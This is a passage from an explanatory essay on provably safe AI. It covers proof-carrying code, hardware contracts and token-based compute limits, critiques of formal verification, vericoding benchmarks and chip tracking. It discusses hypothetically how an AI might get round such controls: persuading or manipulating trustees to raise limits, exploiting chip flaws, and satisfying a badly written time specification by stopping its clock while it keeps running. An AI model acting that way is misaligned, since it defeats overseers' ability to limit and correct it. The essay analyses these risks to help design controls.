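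A programmer gave a similar example in a LessWrong discussion of formal verification. He thinks engineers could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests, they would need a description of that database and of everything else the program might contact. The table shows how the engineers' task grows.

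| What the engineers want to prove | What they have to describe |
|---|---|
| It stops after T steps | A counter |
| It uses no more than its share of memory | The machine's memory |
| It sends nothing out | Every physical path a signal could take |
| It never damages another program | Every program it might contact |
| It never harms people | People, and whatever might affect them |

A limit on resources concerns mainly the machine itself. A breach also happens at a definite moment, so a simple device can stop a program limited to T steps just before step T + 1. Harm, however, may become visible only months after the action that caused it, when switching off the machine no longer helps.

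### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof from single programs to the computers, factories and laboratories that a dangerous AI might use. They begin with proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

An AI can write the program and its proof. People write the specification with AI's help, and the AI is not allowed to write the proof checker. *Provably safe systems* gives the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics with a checker only 300 lines long.

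Finding the proof is the hard part. If each symbol in a proof can be one of two kinds, there are about 10³⁰ possible proofs of 100 symbols, far too many to try. Splitting the problem into two parts, each with a 50-symbol proof, leaves only about 2 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at choosing such splits, as it had become good at choosing moves in chess and Go.

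The next step is hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof. If its sensors detected an attempt to open or alter the device, it would erase its secret keys, leaving it useless to a thief. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a proposed action against a formal rule before allowing it. It might control a drone, a machine that makes DNA, or an AI's supply of computing time. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy experts before it sells a medicine, except that here the hardware would enforce the decision.

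They suggest limiting computing time with a "crypto drip", an idea they credit to Aguirre. The chip would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project and stop the project by withholding them. If the tokens expire quickly, nobody can stockpile them.

### A request for more hours

Suppose the chess robot runs on a chip of this kind. Its contract allows up to 200 hours in total, in blocks of ten, and requires approval from both the owner and an independent referee. The robot has used its first 100 hours and asks for ten more.

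1. The robot submits the program it wants to run and a proof that the program stays on this chip and leaves the time limit alone.
2. The checker goes through the proof line by line. It rejects the request if a single line doesn't follow from the ones before it.
3. The contract looks for digital signatures from the owner and the referee. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check.
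4. The contract adds the ten hours to the 100 the robot has used, and confirms that the total is no more than 200.
5. It issues ten tokens, each good for one hour on this chip.
6. The chip stops when it has used the last token.

The robot can't talk the checker into accepting a bad proof. It can still try to persuade the owner and the referee to sign for more time, but only up to the 200-hour limit. The contract blocks a request for hour 201 even if both have signed, so convincing them that the robot deserves more time is no longer enough to get it.

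Forging a signature would not get the robot to hour 201 either, so its best chance would be a flaw in the chip or a change in the contract. Tegmark and Omohundro propose governing contract changes with a "provable meta-contract", which controls how people create or amend other contracts, for example by setting out a voting procedure.

### Who may change the rule

If the meta-contract lets five of seven trustees raise the 200-hour limit after a 30-day wait, the robot has a reason to persuade five trustees. Someone must also decide who appoints the trustees and whether they can amend the meta-contract. A rule that nobody could change would remove the need for further rules about who can change it, but any mistakes in it would be permanent.

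Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they think it risky to let small groups control anything that could cause a catastrophe. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro (2025) calls keeping "humans in the loop" ineffective and potentially dangerous, because people think too slowly to control such systems and become targets for manipulation. He instead proposes "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people would agree on the rules in advance and contracts would apply them to each action.

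This reduces the number of chances to persuade someone. The guard with a 0.1% chance of giving way in each exchange had a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 exchanges. If trustees instead review the rule four times a year, there are 40 reviews in ten years, and the chance falls to about 4%. This comparison somewhat overstates the contract's advantage, because the system would have three months to prepare for each review, and a successful argument would change the rule for every later request.

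The system might also help write the rules. Omohundro says AI tools for creating contracts will be essential, and he expects AI to translate safety manuals into formal mathematics. A system that does this work could influence its own limits before anyone votes on them. I. J. Good warned of a similar danger in 1970.

### Neural networks without proofs

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro accept that these are messy and hard to verify formally. They would use networks to discover knowledge and methods, then have AI convert the results into ordinary programs with proofs. This depends on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network produces its answers. They argue that networks are powerful because of how they learn, so a good translation into an ordinary program could perform as well as the original network.

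McCluskey points out that training a new network means running it before anyone has proved it safe, which seems to break the plan's rule that powerful hardware runs only safe programs. One solution he suggests is a proof that no information about the network can leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety. Developers would then find it hard to improve a network that failed the check, because they couldn't freely test it to find out why.

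An exchange about Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), an essay on the plan and possible projects, shows why it is difficult to prove things directly about networks. A common method calculates the range in which each number must lie. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always zero. But a simple range calculation treats the two x's as separate numbers between 0 and 1, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. In a large network, such errors grow until the range is too wide to be useful.

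Omohundro replied that better methods keep track of how the numbers are related, or split the range into smaller pieces. He also said that engineers may not need to bound the network. They can ask it for a simpler program that does the job, together with a proof, and not let it act in dangerous settings if it can't supply both.

A resource limit can be enforced without explaining what a network has learned, because the token counter works the same way whatever program the chip runs. Hardware that enforced only budgets could therefore run today's models and train new ones within a fixed allowance. It would guarantee far less than Tegmark and Omohundro want, but would be much closer to the limits Omohundro first proposed.

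### Proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) describes a family of such approaches. These combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether an AI's actions meet the specification in that model.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that the models or the specifications will be good enough soon. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about whether a part of the computer would break. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk of failure to software. On those figures,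 perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Living things are harder to model than a landing. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell, containing two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and a virus might take years to cause harm. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon prove that a machine for making DNA can't produce anything harmful. Engineers would also need detailed measurements of the body they were modelling. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes.

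A reader replied that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. One of their examples is a DNA machine that cannot make certain known pathogens. This is much easier to specify than a machine that cannot make anything harmful, though the restriction would not stop it from making a new pathogen.

Dickson also asks how an inspector could know that a proof describes the machine in front of her, which might contain a faulty part or a hidden back door. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a subtle, real attack that adds a tiny component to a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the component until it gives the attacker access. They want secure factories and designs that are easy to inspect, but people would then also have to trust the factory, its suppliers and the inspectors.

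Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew a different conclusion. He expects stronger attackers and much better mathematical tools, and wants engineers to design physical systems so that proofs about them are possible. He argues that physicists already understand the basic laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Other readers pointed out that engineers connect those models to basic physics through approximations and experiments. Knowing the laws that govern particles does not make it practical to calculate what a virus will do to a patient.

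His immediate aims were also more modest. In the same discussion he wrote that provable protection for hardware would allow "hard controls on the compute available to AIs" and on their ability to copy themselves. Dickson's objections have less force here, because the promise to stop after 100 hours concerns little except the computer and its clock, while most of what can go wrong on Mars lies outside the lander's computer. The main gap is that an AI could run on hardware without such controls. Omohundro accepts that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem, and thinks the greatest risk will come before everyone adopts secure hardware.

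### The unpickable lock

One project people discussed in response to *Provably Safe AI* was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would produce one by the end of 2026. A co-author of that paper accepted the bet in principle, and they agreed that success would require at least three copies of the lock. About six months later, the co-author put his chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

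The result will tell us little if nobody seriously tries. The discussion of the terms is more informative, because the participants struggled to say what picking a lock means. One asked whether a custom device that opened the lock in a surprising way would count. A robot arm that took the key from its owner's pocket presumably would not. Another participant replied that any definition would have unforeseen gaps, and that finding a good definition was a large part of the work. "Harm" and "manipulation" are much harder to define than picking a lock, because a lock is a small metal object with one purpose.

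### How good AI has become at finding proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write programs that provably meet a given specification. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the AI writes. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three formal systems: Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of the proof steps written out.

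| System | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The success rate on a narrower task, verifying programs in Dafny, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These figures date from September 2025, and AI systems have become considerably better at mathematics since then. The three collections differ, so the table does not rank the systems fairly.

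A low success rate means vericoding takes more computation, but it does not make the finished programs unsafe, because the checker rejects any program without a valid proof and the AI can try again. If every attempt at a Lean problem had an independent 27% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one valid proof. Extra attempts help less than this in practice, because some problems are much harder than others.

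Researchers are now moving from test problems to software that people use. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk with the same title as Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay, describes his team's work on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. *AutoSpec* (2026) translates real Rust programs into Lean, where AI agents try to prove properties of them. It uses a mechanical translator because a language model might slightly change a program's meaning, and the proof would then apply to a different program from the one people run.

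### Writing down the right requirement

*AlgoVeri* (2026), another test of AI-written software, divides a verified program into code, a specification and a proof. A checker confirms that the proof shows the code meets the specification, but people still have to judge the specification itself.

Suppose an engineer specifies that the chess robot's recorded running time must never exceed 100 hours. A program that stops the clock after 99 hours and keeps playing meets this requirement, and an AI could supply a valid proof that it does. The mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it, but the proof checker will not detect it. *DafnyCert* (2026) addresses part of this problem by certifying the strength of specifications in Dafny. Such a tool can help engineers find a requirement that allows too much, but they still have to decide what the program should do.

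Someone who had worked in cryptography told Goldhaber and Omohundro that proofs of security often turn out to be wrong, or to use a poor definition of "secure". He expected safety to be harder to define. His example was an AI that persuades someone to give up their goals with an argument that is convincing but false. A contract that forbade manipulation would have to distinguish this precisely from a good argument that changes the person's mind. Omohundro answered that society could begin with simpler rules, such as those for secure voting and banking, and tackle the philosophical questions later. That is sensible, but it leaves an AI free to persuade people with false arguments in the meantime.

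Translating a rule into mathematics also makes it longer. Omohundro reports that formal versions of mathematical texts are four to ten times as long as the originals. At that rate, a 50-page laboratory safety manual would become 200 to 500 pages of formal statements. AI can write them quickly, but someone still has to confirm that they mean the same thing as the manual.

Specifications can improve as engineers learn about the physical world. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same locations can change data stored nearby. Omohundro suggests that an AI could write programs with proofs that they never read memory in these patterns. Engineers could then keep using the flawed chips safely, but only because researchers had already found the flaw.

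Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour is fundamental. He also shows that even simplified forms of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Such checks may still be practical. Since about 2000, engineers have routinely checked chip designs with software for another NP-complete problem, because the cases they meet are usually easier than the worst ones. Even a fast method would be of little use, however, without a specification of what the system should check for.

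The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding work on the whole problem through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple leads. The agency has committed £59 million over three to five years, according to the EA Crux Project, an unofficial wiki. AI that is better at finding proofs should help with the programme's verifier, but models of the physical world also require measurements and experiments.

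Even if formal verification succeeded completely, it might not be enough. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk to AI safety researchers, supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this couldn't compete as a replacement for generally capable AI. A company that sold only programs with proofs would have to compete with others whose systems could attempt almost anything.

### Tracking chips and limiting what they run

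Limits on computing power are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. One estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were all in one place and each was as fast as an Nvidia H100, they could reach Aguirre's proposed cap on a training run, 10²⁷ operations, in about two months.

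The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check whether exported chips have reached a forbidden destination. The options include inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. A signal can establish a limit on distance because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message within ten milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away:

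300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

This proves something about the chip only if the chip itself sends the answer. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could leave a small device in the permitted country to answer in its place.

Nvidia's trade association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

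The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections and does not require them to be random. A company that knew the date could move its chips before the inspectors arrived. The department would also have up to a year after the bill became law to introduce the first requirement. Congress was still negotiating in November whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

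A chip that reports its location can still run any program. To enforce a budget, it would also need a counter that software cannot change, a safe place for its keys, and a way to check tokens. Some of these parts are already in ordinary products, such as the protected area for secret keys that Apple builds into its phones and watches. Combining them in a chip that resists a determined owner is harder, and Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved research problems.

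Such a chip would also create new weaknesses. Whoever controls the supply of tokens can switch off every machine that depends on them, so a thief who stole the regulator's keys might be able to shut down hospitals or let a dangerous system run indefinitely. An attacker could also trigger a chip's tamper sensors on purpose, making it erase its keys and stop doing useful work.
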